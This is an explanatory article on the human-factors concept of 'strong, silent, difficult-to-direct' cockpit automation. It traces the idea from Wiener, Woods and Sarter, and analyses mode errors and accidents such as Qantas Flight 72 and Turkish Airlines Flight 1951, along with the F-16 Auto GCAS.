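# Strong, Silent and Difficult-to-Direct Automation

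## Where the phrase comes from and what it describes

"Strong, silent, difficult to direct" describes automation that can act with great authority, shows people little of what it is doing, and is hard to redirect when time is short. David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who study how people work with complex machines, arrived at the phrase in the 1990s by listening to airline pilots and flight instructors talk about cockpit computers. Researchers have since applied it to drug pumps, trading software and other systems that act on their own.

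Automation is strong when it has a lot of authority, meaning that it is allowed and able to do much without a person's approval and that its actions are hard to oppose. It is silent when it has low observability, meaning that people must think hard to work out from the available data what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, even if all the data is on a screen. It is difficult to direct when a person cannot easily change what it is doing without switching it off and taking over by hand.

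Authority is easy to confuse with autonomy, which is the degree to which a system starts and carries out actions without a human instruction immediately beforehand. For example, a coffee machine on a timer has considerable autonomy but almost no authority.

### The cockpit and the pilot's job

An airliner's autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb, and the autothrottle sets engine thrust. Pilots type their route, and the altitudes and speeds they want along it, into a computer called the flight management system, which then sends the autopilot and autothrottle one target after another.

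Sarter and Woods (1993) explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that pilots can use this equipment at several levels. At the highest level, the crew programs a sequence of targets that the aircraft follows without further input, which suits the long, predictable cruise. When an air traffic controller wants a quick change near an airport, the pilot switches to a lower level, dials a single heading or altitude into a panel, and presses the button for the matching function. Each of these options is a mode, a setting that determines how the automation behaves and interprets the pilot's entries. The flight mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations on each pilot's main flight screen, shows which modes are active.

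Modes also change without the pilot selecting them, which researchers call an indirect mode change. On the Boeing 737-300, an autopilot holding a chosen vertical speed would switch to a different mode as a protective measure if the climb or descent pushed the airspeed out of its permitted range, and the aircraft's vertical rate could then change dramatically. Envelope protection goes further, using flight-control functions to keep an aircraft within set limits of speed, angle or load, even against the pilot's input if necessary.

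Some protective functions depend on the angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A faulty vane sends a false angle to every function that relies on it.

With all this, pilots went from flying the aircraft with their hands and feet to spending most of a flight instructing the automation, watching it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) distinguishes it from two other roles. A driver working a manual gearbox in city traffic is *in* the loop, and someone asleep while the coffee machine brews on its timer is *out* of it. The pilot of an automated airliner is *on* the loop, without direct control of the machine but obliged to take control at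 short notice. Barshi, a NASA researcher who also holds an airline pilot's certificate, considers this the tricky role. To supervise the coffee machine overnight, for example, a person would need some indication of its state, knowledge of the sequence of states it should pass through, and probably an alarm set to go off just before each transition.

The move from controller to supervisor reduced physical effort but required more planning, choosing between alternatives, and monitoring, as Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, noted of the new flight decks in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described a problem with this shift in her 1983 paper "The ironies of automation". As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) retells her argument, the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the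 human contribution becomes, because an unskilled supervisor would not know what to look for and would be useless when the time came to take over.

### From literal-minded machines to "wrong, strong, and silent"

The oldest part of the idea dates to 1950, before cockpits had computers, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its internal model of the world but cannot detect that the model is wrong. For example, an aircraft may have a protective function that lowers the nose whenever the angle of attack reads too high. If the vane that measures this angle sticks at a high reading during level flight, the function will lower the nose and the aircraft will descend towards the ground, even though the control logic is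 working as designed.

For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), Earl Wiener spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was an early "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens had replaced many of the dials. The pilots were mostly enthusiastic, but they had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Of those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 percent agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener also reported that the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised", so these complaints were not about frequent breakdowns.

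Wiener summed up what he heard in three questions: "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth in 1993: "How in the world did we get into that mode?" Later authors sometimes credit all four to Wiener. Barshi, Degani and colleagues remark in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pilots still ask these questions in present-day cockpits.

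Woods and Sarter (1998) then pulled together a decade of such work in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA dated January 1998. They wrote that pilots and instructors had told them of features of their automated systems that were "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct" under time pressure. This is more guarded than the slogan that came out of it, because it concerns only some features of the automation, which are silent only sometimes. The report paraphrases the pilots and instructors, so the adjectives may well be the researchers' own. A book chapter with the same title, Woods and Sarter (2000), brought the work to a wider readership.

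The 1998 report also added to Earl Wiener's list of questions, and the additions show where "difficult to direct" came from. His original questions all concern silence, because people ask them when they cannot see what the machine is doing. The new entries include "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and the complaint that there must be *some* way to get it to do what the pilot wants. A pilot who says that may fully understand the situation and still not know how to redirect the machine.

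In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Woods restate the warning for automation in general. They combine the two strands by adding the word "wrong", which refers to Norbert Wiener's literal-mindedness, where the automation does what would be right in a different situation from the one it is in. They argue, drawing on the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, that the risk grows as organisations deploy systems with more autonomy and give them more authority. The new word separates the trigger, which is the automation's mistaken model of its surroundings, from the conditions that make it dangerous. Every automated system will have a mistaken model at some point, and the other properties determine whether a supervisor can catch and correct the mistake. Barshi reads the paper as a call to designers to at least eliminate the silence of strong automation,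 since nobody can eliminate every way for it to be wrong.

### Automation surprise and mode error

Much of this literature relies on two technical terms, "automation surprise" and "mode error". An automation surprise occurs when the automation acts, or fails to act, in a way its supervisor did not expect. A mode error is narrower, and Woods and Sarter define it as carrying out an intention in a way that would be right if the device were in one mode, when it is actually in another.

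Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit display that shows how a mode error can happen. On one type of glass-cockpit aircraft, pilots set the descent in a single window, and the number meant either a vertical speed or an angle, depending on the active mode. Although "two thousand five hundred feet" per minute and "two-point-five degrees" are easy to tell apart when spoken, they looked almost the same in the window. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who wanted the angle and got the vertical speed would descend roughly four times as fast as intended, and the crew might not realize it until they noticed the ground coming up.

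Surprises can also start from an ordinary omission. A 737-300 pilot reported to the same researchers that a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They complied but did not change the cruise altitude stored in the flight management system. All the automatics were engaged, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the computer should have begun the descent. By the time the pilots had worked out why, they were past that point and their airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they did start down, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft up to its maximum speed.

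Mode problems also occur with older equipment. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed far off its route. Barshi thinks the pilots probably did not realise that their autopilot was still in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, and had never switched to navigation mode, which would have followed the planned route.

### What kind of claim it is

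"Strong, silent, difficult to direct" names a recurring pattern of breakdowns, and Woods and Sarter use it as a guide to design. They define observability as an amount of mental work but give no unit for it, and they set no threshold beyond which a system counts as strong or silent. They recommend that displays warn a crew as automation nears the extreme of its authority, but they leave open how to define "extreme" for the circumstances of the flight. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether the phrase applies to the same autopilot. The framework does give them a set of things to check and one rule, that observability has to rise with autonomy and authority.

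The evidence behind the phrase mostly shows that a problem exists and what forms it takes. Woods and Sarter drew on surveys, observation of pilots in training, simulator studies, incident reports, and parallel findings among doctors using computerised equipment in critical care. For the 737-300 survey, they sent questionnaires to 887 pilots at one airline, asking specifically for stories of surprises, and got 135 back, about 15 percent. Such replies are useful for cataloguing difficulties but a poor basis for estimating how often they occur, since pilots with a story to tell had more reason to answer.

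Woods and Sarter's central claim is that accidents involving a working aircraft and a confused crew are breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, which have to work as a single team. They reject the two explanations people tend to choose between, human error and too much automation. Designers who blamed human error told them that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew's behaviour was erratic. In a 1997 presentation, Airbus similarly described "clear misuse of automation" in crashes of trouble-free aircraft.

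Their best argument concerns mode error, which requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes. Attributing the error wholly to the pilot or the device is therefore wrong. They extend this reasoning to accidents in general, which have many contributors, each necessary but sufficient only in combination, so they see no progress in shifting the blame from the pilot to the designer.

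Accident analyses at the time attributed some 70 to 75 percent of aviation mishaps to breakdowns in human performance. A reader who takes that figure as a measure of bad piloting will want to retrain the pilots, give them more procedures to follow or remove them, none of which changes the modes and displays.

The difficulties described as "coordination breakdown" also occur without accidents. Woods and Sarter saw them directly in full-mission simulations. In airline service, they occurred occasionally and mostly did no harm, but they contributed significantly to a small number of accidents. This evidence is the better reply to the objection that the term could fit any accident in which a person and a machine were both present. That objection has some merit, and the jointly-sufficient argument does not answer it. More than half of Earl Wiener's experienced 757 pilots acknowledged the problem,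 so incompetence is a weak explanation for it.

The 737-300 survey offers some evidence against the rival diagnosis, that there is too much automation. The aircraft's flight management system automated both horizontal and vertical navigation, yet the largest group of reported problems concerned the vertical modes. For horizontal navigation, the pilots had a moving map that showed at a glance where the aircraft was and where it would go next. They had nothing comparable for the vertical path, and several said they could not picture what the computer was going to do. The comparison is imperfect because vertical navigation is inherently harder, involving altitude, speed and time. But if the amount of automation were the cause, the horizontal modes should have given more trouble than they did.

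## Strong automation and the authority it is given

An airliner's flight management computer, like the coffee machine on its timer, has more autonomy than authority. It can guide the aircraft for a whole flight without further input, but a pilot who dislikes a turn can override it with the heading dial.

The opposite combination exists on fly-by-wire aircraft, where a function with almost no autonomy can have complete authority within a narrow field. Computers on these aircraft read the pilot's stick inputs and work out how far to move the control surfaces. Many of the aircraft have a limit that keeps the pilot from overstressing the airframe. The limit takes effect only when the pilot pulls too hard, and it never starts a manoeuvre itself. When it does take effect, the aircraft delivers less than the pilot commanded.

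### Olson's five properties

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), US Air Force major Wesley Olson lists five properties that make automation hard to supervise: authority, autonomy, complexity, coupling and low observability. The list, which he took from earlier work by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, treats authority and autonomy as separate properties. It is useful because each property causes a different kind of problem.

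Autonomy causes harm by delaying the effects of errors. A wrong entry that a pilot types before taxiing may not affect the aircraft's path until many hours later, when the pilot's memory of it has faded. On a long-haul flight, a relief crew who never saw the entry may be flying by then.

Complex automation is hard to predict because many components and calculations lie behind each behaviour. In a 1999 experiment, Olson tested pilots on a system that automatically loaded controllers' instructions into the aircraft's computers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to notice when the system behaved incorrectly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

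Coupling means components feed one another, so a single entry can have effects in places the pilot was not thinking about. Pilots of automated aircraft mostly check whether the instruments show what they expect, which is a poor way to notice that the automation is also doing something else. "Silent" in "strong, silent, difficult to direct" refers to low observability.

Olson describes three ways a machine can limit what the pilot can do. These include being physically impossible to oppose and reaching decisions by a process too complicated for the pilot to check. In one study of a flight-planning aid, pilots often followed risky suggestions when the aid had not accounted for where hazardous weather was heading. Calling this "authority" stretches the word rather far, since the aid controlled nothing and the pilots were free to ignore it.

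The remaining limit is that automation can be hard to reprogram. In a survey of glass-cockpit pilots, more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, not taking over by hand. This is a problem of directability, which Olson's list does not include as a separate entry. Distinguishing directability from authority is useful because better controls may solve a reprogramming problem but do not help a pilot whose input the computer blocks.

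Olson thinks designers can correct low observability by applying what is already known about displays. The other four properties are harder to reduce, because a capable system often has to be complex, coupled and autonomous to do its job. If a function has the authority to limit the pilot, he says designers must judge that its benefits, such as preventing a stall, outweigh its potential drawbacks.

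### The parts of authority

A designer or regulator needs a more specific description than "strong" to make that judgement. The most basic fact about a function's authority is which variables it controls. An autothrottle controls only thrust. Pitch, the angle of the nose, is more complicated because two surfaces on the tail affect it. The elevator is a hinged surface that responds at once when the pilot pushes or pulls the controls. The horizontal stabiliser is the larger surface in front of it, which the trim system moves so that the pilot doesn't have to keep a steady pressure on the controls.

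In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. As Olson recounts it, the autopilot raised the nose with the trim while the pilots, still trying to land, pushed it down with the elevator. On that aircraft, at that time, pushing against the autopilot did not override it. The nose rose until it was nearly vertical, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. A list of the surfaces that the pilots and the autopilot each controlled would have shown that they could work against each other.

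How far and how fast the function can move the variable also matters. A function that can shift the elevator by at most four degrees can do only limited harm when its information is false. A slow function gives the supervisor time to notice a problem. Designers can set both limits without knowing what will go wrong.

Some functions stay off once a person has stopped them, while others start again as soon as their trigger condition returns. MCAS, the automatic nose-down function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was one that restarted. A function that restarts can gain a great deal of authority even if each movement is small, because the movements add up.

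A pilot may be able to overpower the function by pulling harder, may need to use a particular switch, or may have to wait until the function finishes. The statement "the pilot can override it" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the pilot does so and how long it takes.

It also matters who delegated the authority. A pilot who selects a climb rate knowingly hands over a specific task at a specific moment, while designers hand over other tasks years earlier, for every flight. Olson's example is the goal, built into autopilots, of keeping airspeed between a minimum and a maximum. He expected data links to add goals from people and computers on the ground. Pilots tend to be less aware of goals they did not set, so these are harder to coordinate with.

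When designers delegate authority to automation, they can also put the captain in what Olson calls a double bind. The captain remains legally and morally responsible for the flight but may lack the power to take every action the flight requires. Because intervening may be impossible once a conflict starts, the captain has to foresee the conflict, but nobody can foresee everything a complex system will do.

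### Indirect mode changes

In an indirect mode change, the automation acts first on authority delegated by the pilot and then on authority delegated by the designer. The 737-300's protective mode change is an example. Suppose a pilot selects vertical-speed mode and sets a steep climb. The autopilot holds that rate by adjusting the pitch. The engines produce less thrust as the aircraft climbs, and eventually they cannot sustain both the climb rate and the airspeed. The autopilot keeps to the rate, so the airspeed falls.

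At the edge of the permitted range, the protective switch gives priority to airspeed, so the aircraft lowers its nose and the climb rate drops. The automation has replaced the pilot's last instruction, to climb at a particular rate, with a goal the pilot did not enter. If the crew miss the new abbreviation on the mode display, their first sign of the change may be that the aircraft is not climbing as they expect.

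Woods and Sarter attribute such changes to the system's interpretation of the pilot's entry, its internal logic, and the outside conditions it senses. Only the entry comes directly from the pilot. Pressing the same button can therefore produce different results on two flights if the aircraft's weight, the wind or the temperature differs.

The automation should sometimes depart from the crew's last instruction. A climb held at a fixed rate regardless of airspeed can end in a stall, and the protective switch exists to prevent that. But the crew's instruction had an exception attached, which they may not have had in mind when they gave it.

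A related problem can occur without any change of mode. Olson reports that on the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft, entering a new landing runway made the flight management computer delete the altitude limits stored for the approach. The computer could not prompt the pilot to confirm the deletion, so designers had to decide in advance whether to keep the limits. They assumed that a change of runway would often mean landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent path.

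That assumption fails when a controller merely moves the aircraft to a parallel runway and expects the crew to keep to the old altitude limits, which the computer has deleted. Research that Olson cites found that pilots often did not check for the deletion and so missed it. The aircraft could then break an altitude restriction without anyone having chosen to. The computer's extra authority here is only the power to erase a few numbers, but, like the 737-300's change of mode, it goes beyond what the pilot asked for.

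### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth abruptly pitched nose-down while cruising in clear weather at 37,000 feet, and did so again less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces both events to commands from the aircraft's flight control computers.

The autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the first pitch-down, when one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values, and the captain was flying by hand. Protective functions in the computers between his sidestick and the tail had the authority to pitch the aircraft down, and they work whether or not an autopilot is on. None of the caution messages the crew received before the pitch-down indicated a problem with the flight controls.

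The false values came in short spikes, probably because the faulty unit attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The computers had several defences against bad data. For most measurements they used the middle of three readings, so a single wrong value had no influence. Airbus could not safely do this with the angle of attack, because one sensor is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, and the middle reading would then come from one of them even when the left-hand sensor is the most accurate.

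The computers therefore averaged the reading from the left with one of the readings from the right, and checked both against the middle value of all three. If either strayed too far from that value, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they stopped using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2-second waiting period ended, the computers accepted the current average for one sample without comparing it with the third reading or limiting how fast it could change. A spike lasting less than a second, followed by another that was present at exactly that moment, therefore got past every check. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first pitch-down, the true angle was 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees.

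Two functions responded to this figure. The high angle-of-attack protection, which prevents stalls, could move the elevator by about four degrees in those conditions. Another function, which counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed, could add six. Together they commanded ten degrees of nose-down elevator, and the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but this had no effect on the pitch for about 1.8 seconds, or for about 2.8 seconds during the second event. Each time, the aircraft then responded normally and he recovered, after losing 690 feet in the first event and 400 feet in the second.

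The first command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened.

The authority of these functions had tight limits. The high-speed function worked only above Mach 0.65 and with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Below 500 feet, the stall protection needed two seconds of high readings before it acted, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second, before the protection could act. If the value reaching the protections had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have reverted to a simpler set of control rules without the stall protection, so a larger error would have produced a weaker command. These limits are a large part of why the ATSB judged it very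 unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

The pilots' inability to overpower the functions may not have been the most harmful feature of the case, although it is the most alarming. A pilot needs time to notice a movement and react to it, and the people who hit the ceiling did so within a couple of seconds. An override that worked instantly would have reduced the height loss and perhaps some of the injuries, but a better check on the data would have protected the passengers more reliably because the functions acted so fast.

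In its safety assessment before the aircraft entered service, Airbus had considered the possibility that a falsely high angle of attack could cause a pitch-down, but it had not identified how this would happen on Flight 72. Engineers had introduced the flaw when they redesigned the algorithm to fix a different problem found in flight tests. Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. That rate, fewer than four per hundred million hours, was within the limit that certification guidance set for an event of this severity. Airbus has since changed the algorithm so that false data from any one of the three units no longer affects it, as the ATSB (2011) notes in its record of the safety issue.

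### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, or Auto GCAS, takes more control from the pilot than the A330's protections do. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity. It is meant to save pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

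Older ground-collision systems warned pilots and relied on them to act. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011), a paper by the system's developers, argued that another substantial fall in accident rates would require a system that also takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then gives control back. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, had reached a similar view when he reviewed the programme in 2003. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

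Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system prompts the pilot to evade. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes over and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe course. According to *Auto GCAS*, a description by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the system starts the manoeuvre at the last instant when it can still prevent the impact.

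This timing follows from the design requirements, which Airman Magazine lists in order of priority as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", so the system's whole purpose ranks last. The first requirement means that the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second means that it must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.

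The order makes sense because fighter pilots often point their aircraft at the ground on purpose. A system that stepped in early would catch every unconscious pilot, but it would also take the controls from many who were diving deliberately. Auto GCAS waits until a conscious pilot would already have pulled up, so it can use the pilot's inaction as evidence that the pilot needs help.

Lockheed Martin states that the pilot has an override. How much power the override should have was disputed during development. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that the test team at first let the pilot override the system at all times, because pilots were adamant that they have final authority over their aircraft. Extensive testing and discussions with test pilots of the F-22, another fighter, changed that attitude. The case for an absolute override is weaker here than in most cockpits, since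 the system exists for moments when the pilot is unconscious or the pilot's judgement has failed, and a disoriented pilot may believe that the recovery is a mistake.

The Air Force Research Laboratory ended its testing of Auto-GCAS in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, with no failures according to Airman Magazine. By 2016, the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s. That year, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor called "recover" over the radio but got no response. Less than four seconds before the jet would have hit the ground, the system rolled it upright and made it climb. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes this as the fourth confirmed save.

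A later tally in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system and has an interest in its success, but some of these cases are hard to dispute, because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have crashed. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain is a projection and deserves more caution. A count of saves also leaves out how often the system intervenes when nobody needs it.

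NLR reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not have similar technology. Flight 72 suggests they would have to account for people who are not strapped in. A fighter pilot is strapped into the seat and trained to withstand high G forces, while people in an airliner may be walking around the cabin during cruise. The same manoeuvre, triggered by similar false data, would do far more harm in the airliner. How much authority is acceptable therefore depends on the people aboard as well as on the machine.

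Auto GCAS has more authority than the functions that injured the passengers of Flight 72, and it has saved pilots' lives because of that authority. Some of those pilots would have died if it could only issue warnings or if it disengaged at the first touch of the stick. The A330's stall protection exists for a similar reason, but its benefits are harder to count. There is a recording when Auto GCAS saves an unconscious pilot, but an airliner that never comes close to a stall lands normally, and only a false alarm leads to an investigation. Accident reports alone will therefore make strong automation look worse than it is.

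## Silent automation and the difficulty of seeing what it is doing

Woods and Sarter found that when the automation does something the crew did not intend, pilots generally learn of it from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from a display. The aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, or stays level past the point where it should have started down. By then the crew may have too little time to recover. The cockpit displays do carry data about the automation's state, but the crews had not noticed the mismatch there.

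Woods and Sarter therefore separate observability from data availability, which means only that the data exists in some form somewhere. Observability also depends on what the observer knows. Some autothrottles have a mode labelled HOLD, in which they do not manage airspeed. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that a pilot can see that label and still not understand what it implies. Observability depends on the situation too. On a Boeing 737, the label RETARD can mean that the autothrottle has pulled the engines back to idle for touchdown. The label looks the same at any height, but idle thrust is routine a few feet above the runway and dangerous if it persists at 1,000 feet.

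Woods and Sarter's test of observability is whether the displays help people notice more than they were specifically looking for or expecting. The moving map passes this test because a pilot who glances at it to check the distance to the next turn will also see if the route beyond that turn heads in the wrong direction.

Mode labels are a poor way to show pilots what the automation is doing, because each is a small abbreviation that a pilot has to read, interpret and compare with what they remember intending. The labels show the current setting but not what will follow it. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it". Telling crews to watch the labels closely or call out each change generally does not help, and Woods and Sarter doubt that small adjustments to the labels would either.

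The test has no pass mark, and it is hard to apply fairly after an accident, when investigators already know which label mattered. Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who say all the necessary data was available, and wonder why nobody put it together, are describing availability in hindsight.

### Silent compensation

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific. The uneven thrust would have swung the nose to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it. As the engine weakened, the autopilot corrected more, until it reached its limit and could no longer keep the aircraft stable. The crew did not have enough time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it was badly damaged.

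The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this case in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper written for a Royal Society meeting, to argue that the problem was missing feedback, not automation itself. An autopilot compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. The crew sees only the uncorrected part in the aircraft's attitude and heading, and this stays close to zero as long as the autopilot can keep up, even as the correction grows. The better the autopilot does its job, the less warning the crew gets before the correction reaches its limit and all of the remaining disturbance appears at once.

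Woods and Sarter call the result a bumpy transfer of control, in which a person takes over late and unprepared. Uneven ice buildup on the wings can lead to one in the same way. Woods and Sarter add that the demands on people's attention and communication rise as problems in the underlying process grow, so crew members have to work out what the automation has been doing just when they have the least attention to spare.

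A crew can discover by chance what silent automation is doing. Norman quotes a captain's 1987 report to NASA's voluntary incident system about a three-engine aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet. The second officer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although all three engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been holding it level by turning the wheel, which was in full view of all three men.

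Norman then asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. He expects the first officer would soon say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Much of his argument depends on this comparison, which is only a thought experiment. It also assumes that crew members talk to each other, and another of his cases shows that they don't always. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated on the approach. The first officer made his call-outs and got no reply, but that was not unusual because this captain rarely replied to anyone. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

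Norman cites these cases to show that silence is dangerous even without automation, and they do support that. They also mean that a machine should be held to the standard of a good colleague, since an average one may keep quiet. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer again missed the tilted wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. One informal trial proves little, but ignorance of the danger cannot have been the reason he missed it.

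Norman suggested that designers leave out this feedback partly because the automation works without it. An engineer asked to build a device that holds the wings level has finished when the wings stay level. He thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual rudder use or a fuel mismatch. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would recognise an anomaly its designers had not listed and raise it as naturally as a colleague would. He concluded that the automation of the time was not powerful enough, because it could take over the work but could not comment on it.

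### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traced the accident back to a false height reading.

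The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle uses the left one and switches to the right one only if the left system detects a fault in itself. On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet and marked it as valid. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter, and both worked correctly. Boeing's documentation implied that a problem on the left would not matter in this arrangement. No manual or training course explained that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter. This dependence dated from the original 737 design, which favoured the captain's side.

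Controllers lined the aircraft up with the runway late, when it was already above the glide path, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to it. The crew had to lose height and speed at the same time, so they selected a descent of 1,400 feet a minute. The autothrottle then entered a mode intended for the last 27 feet of a landing and moved the thrust levers to idle. About 100 seconds later, at 460 feet, the stick shaker went off, rattling the control column to warn of an approaching stall.

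| Time after starting down from 2,000 feet | What the crew could have seen | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 seconds | The autothrottle label changes from MCP SPD to RETARD | The crew want to descend and slow down, so they expect idle thrust |
| About 60 seconds | The thrust levers stay at idle after the crew set the flaps for landing | Thrust should normally increase here |
| About 75 seconds | Airspeed drops below the selected 144 knots | The pilots are working through a late landing checklist |
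| About 85 seconds | The nose rises from 5 degrees towards 10 | The checklist continues |
| About 90 seconds | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes | The crew are finishing the checklist and warning the cabin crew |

For the first 75 seconds the aircraft did what the crew wanted. To catch the problem then, they would have had to read the label or notice that the thrust levers had failed to move, and the Board considers an absence of change very difficult to notice. Meanwhile the autopilot was silently compensating for another automated system's error. It raised the nose to preserve lift as speed fell, which kept the aircraft on the glide path, so a pilot who checked the flight path would have seen nothing wrong.

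The altimeter fault was noticeable elsewhere in the cockpit. It set off landing gear warnings five times, showed a height of minus 8 feet on the captain's display, and lit an amber speed-brake light during the checklist, where the crew spent nine seconds moving the lever in and out. Both the captain and the safety pilot, a third pilot observing the training flight, remarked on the radio altimeter. They knew about the fault but not what it would do. Of all the odd indications, only the word RETARD pointed to the autothrottle. More alerts of the same sort would not have helped, since the crew already had several that did not lead them to the autothrottle.

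Missing the airspeed is harder to excuse, because it was on both main displays and three pilots failed to notice it for about 25 seconds. The Board partly explains this by the display's design. On the round dials in older cockpits, a pilot could recognise a low speed from the position of the needle. The newer vertical tape requires more reading and thought. When the captain called out 500 feet, he could have read that height on one side of the display. The other side, at the same eye level, showed a speed about 19 knots too low.

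When the stick shaker went off, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took over the controls, apparently interrupting him, and the autothrottle, still switched on, pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots pushed them fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled about 350 feet above the ground, too low for such a bumpy transfer of control.

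The Board faulted the crew as well as the displays. Under the airline's rules, the captain should have broken off the approach at 1,000 feet, because the flaps and thrust were not set and the checklist was not finished. Doing so would probably have saved the aircraft even if no one understood the autothrottle. The Board also concluded that the crew had failed to monitor speed and pitch, but that they could not have been expected to work out what the altimeter warnings meant.

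Boeing had faced the same question in 2004, when it reviewed two reports of false negative heights triggering this mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided that there was no safety problem, partly because it judged that pilots had enough warnings and indications to step in. There was some support for this, since none of the five similar events that airlines reported in 2003, or the two in 2008, led to an accident. But Boeing was assuming that a busy crew would notice an indication on a screen. Software that compared the two altimeters would have relied less on the pilots. Boeing had such software on new aircraft from 2006, but about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. Later tests also showed that it did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

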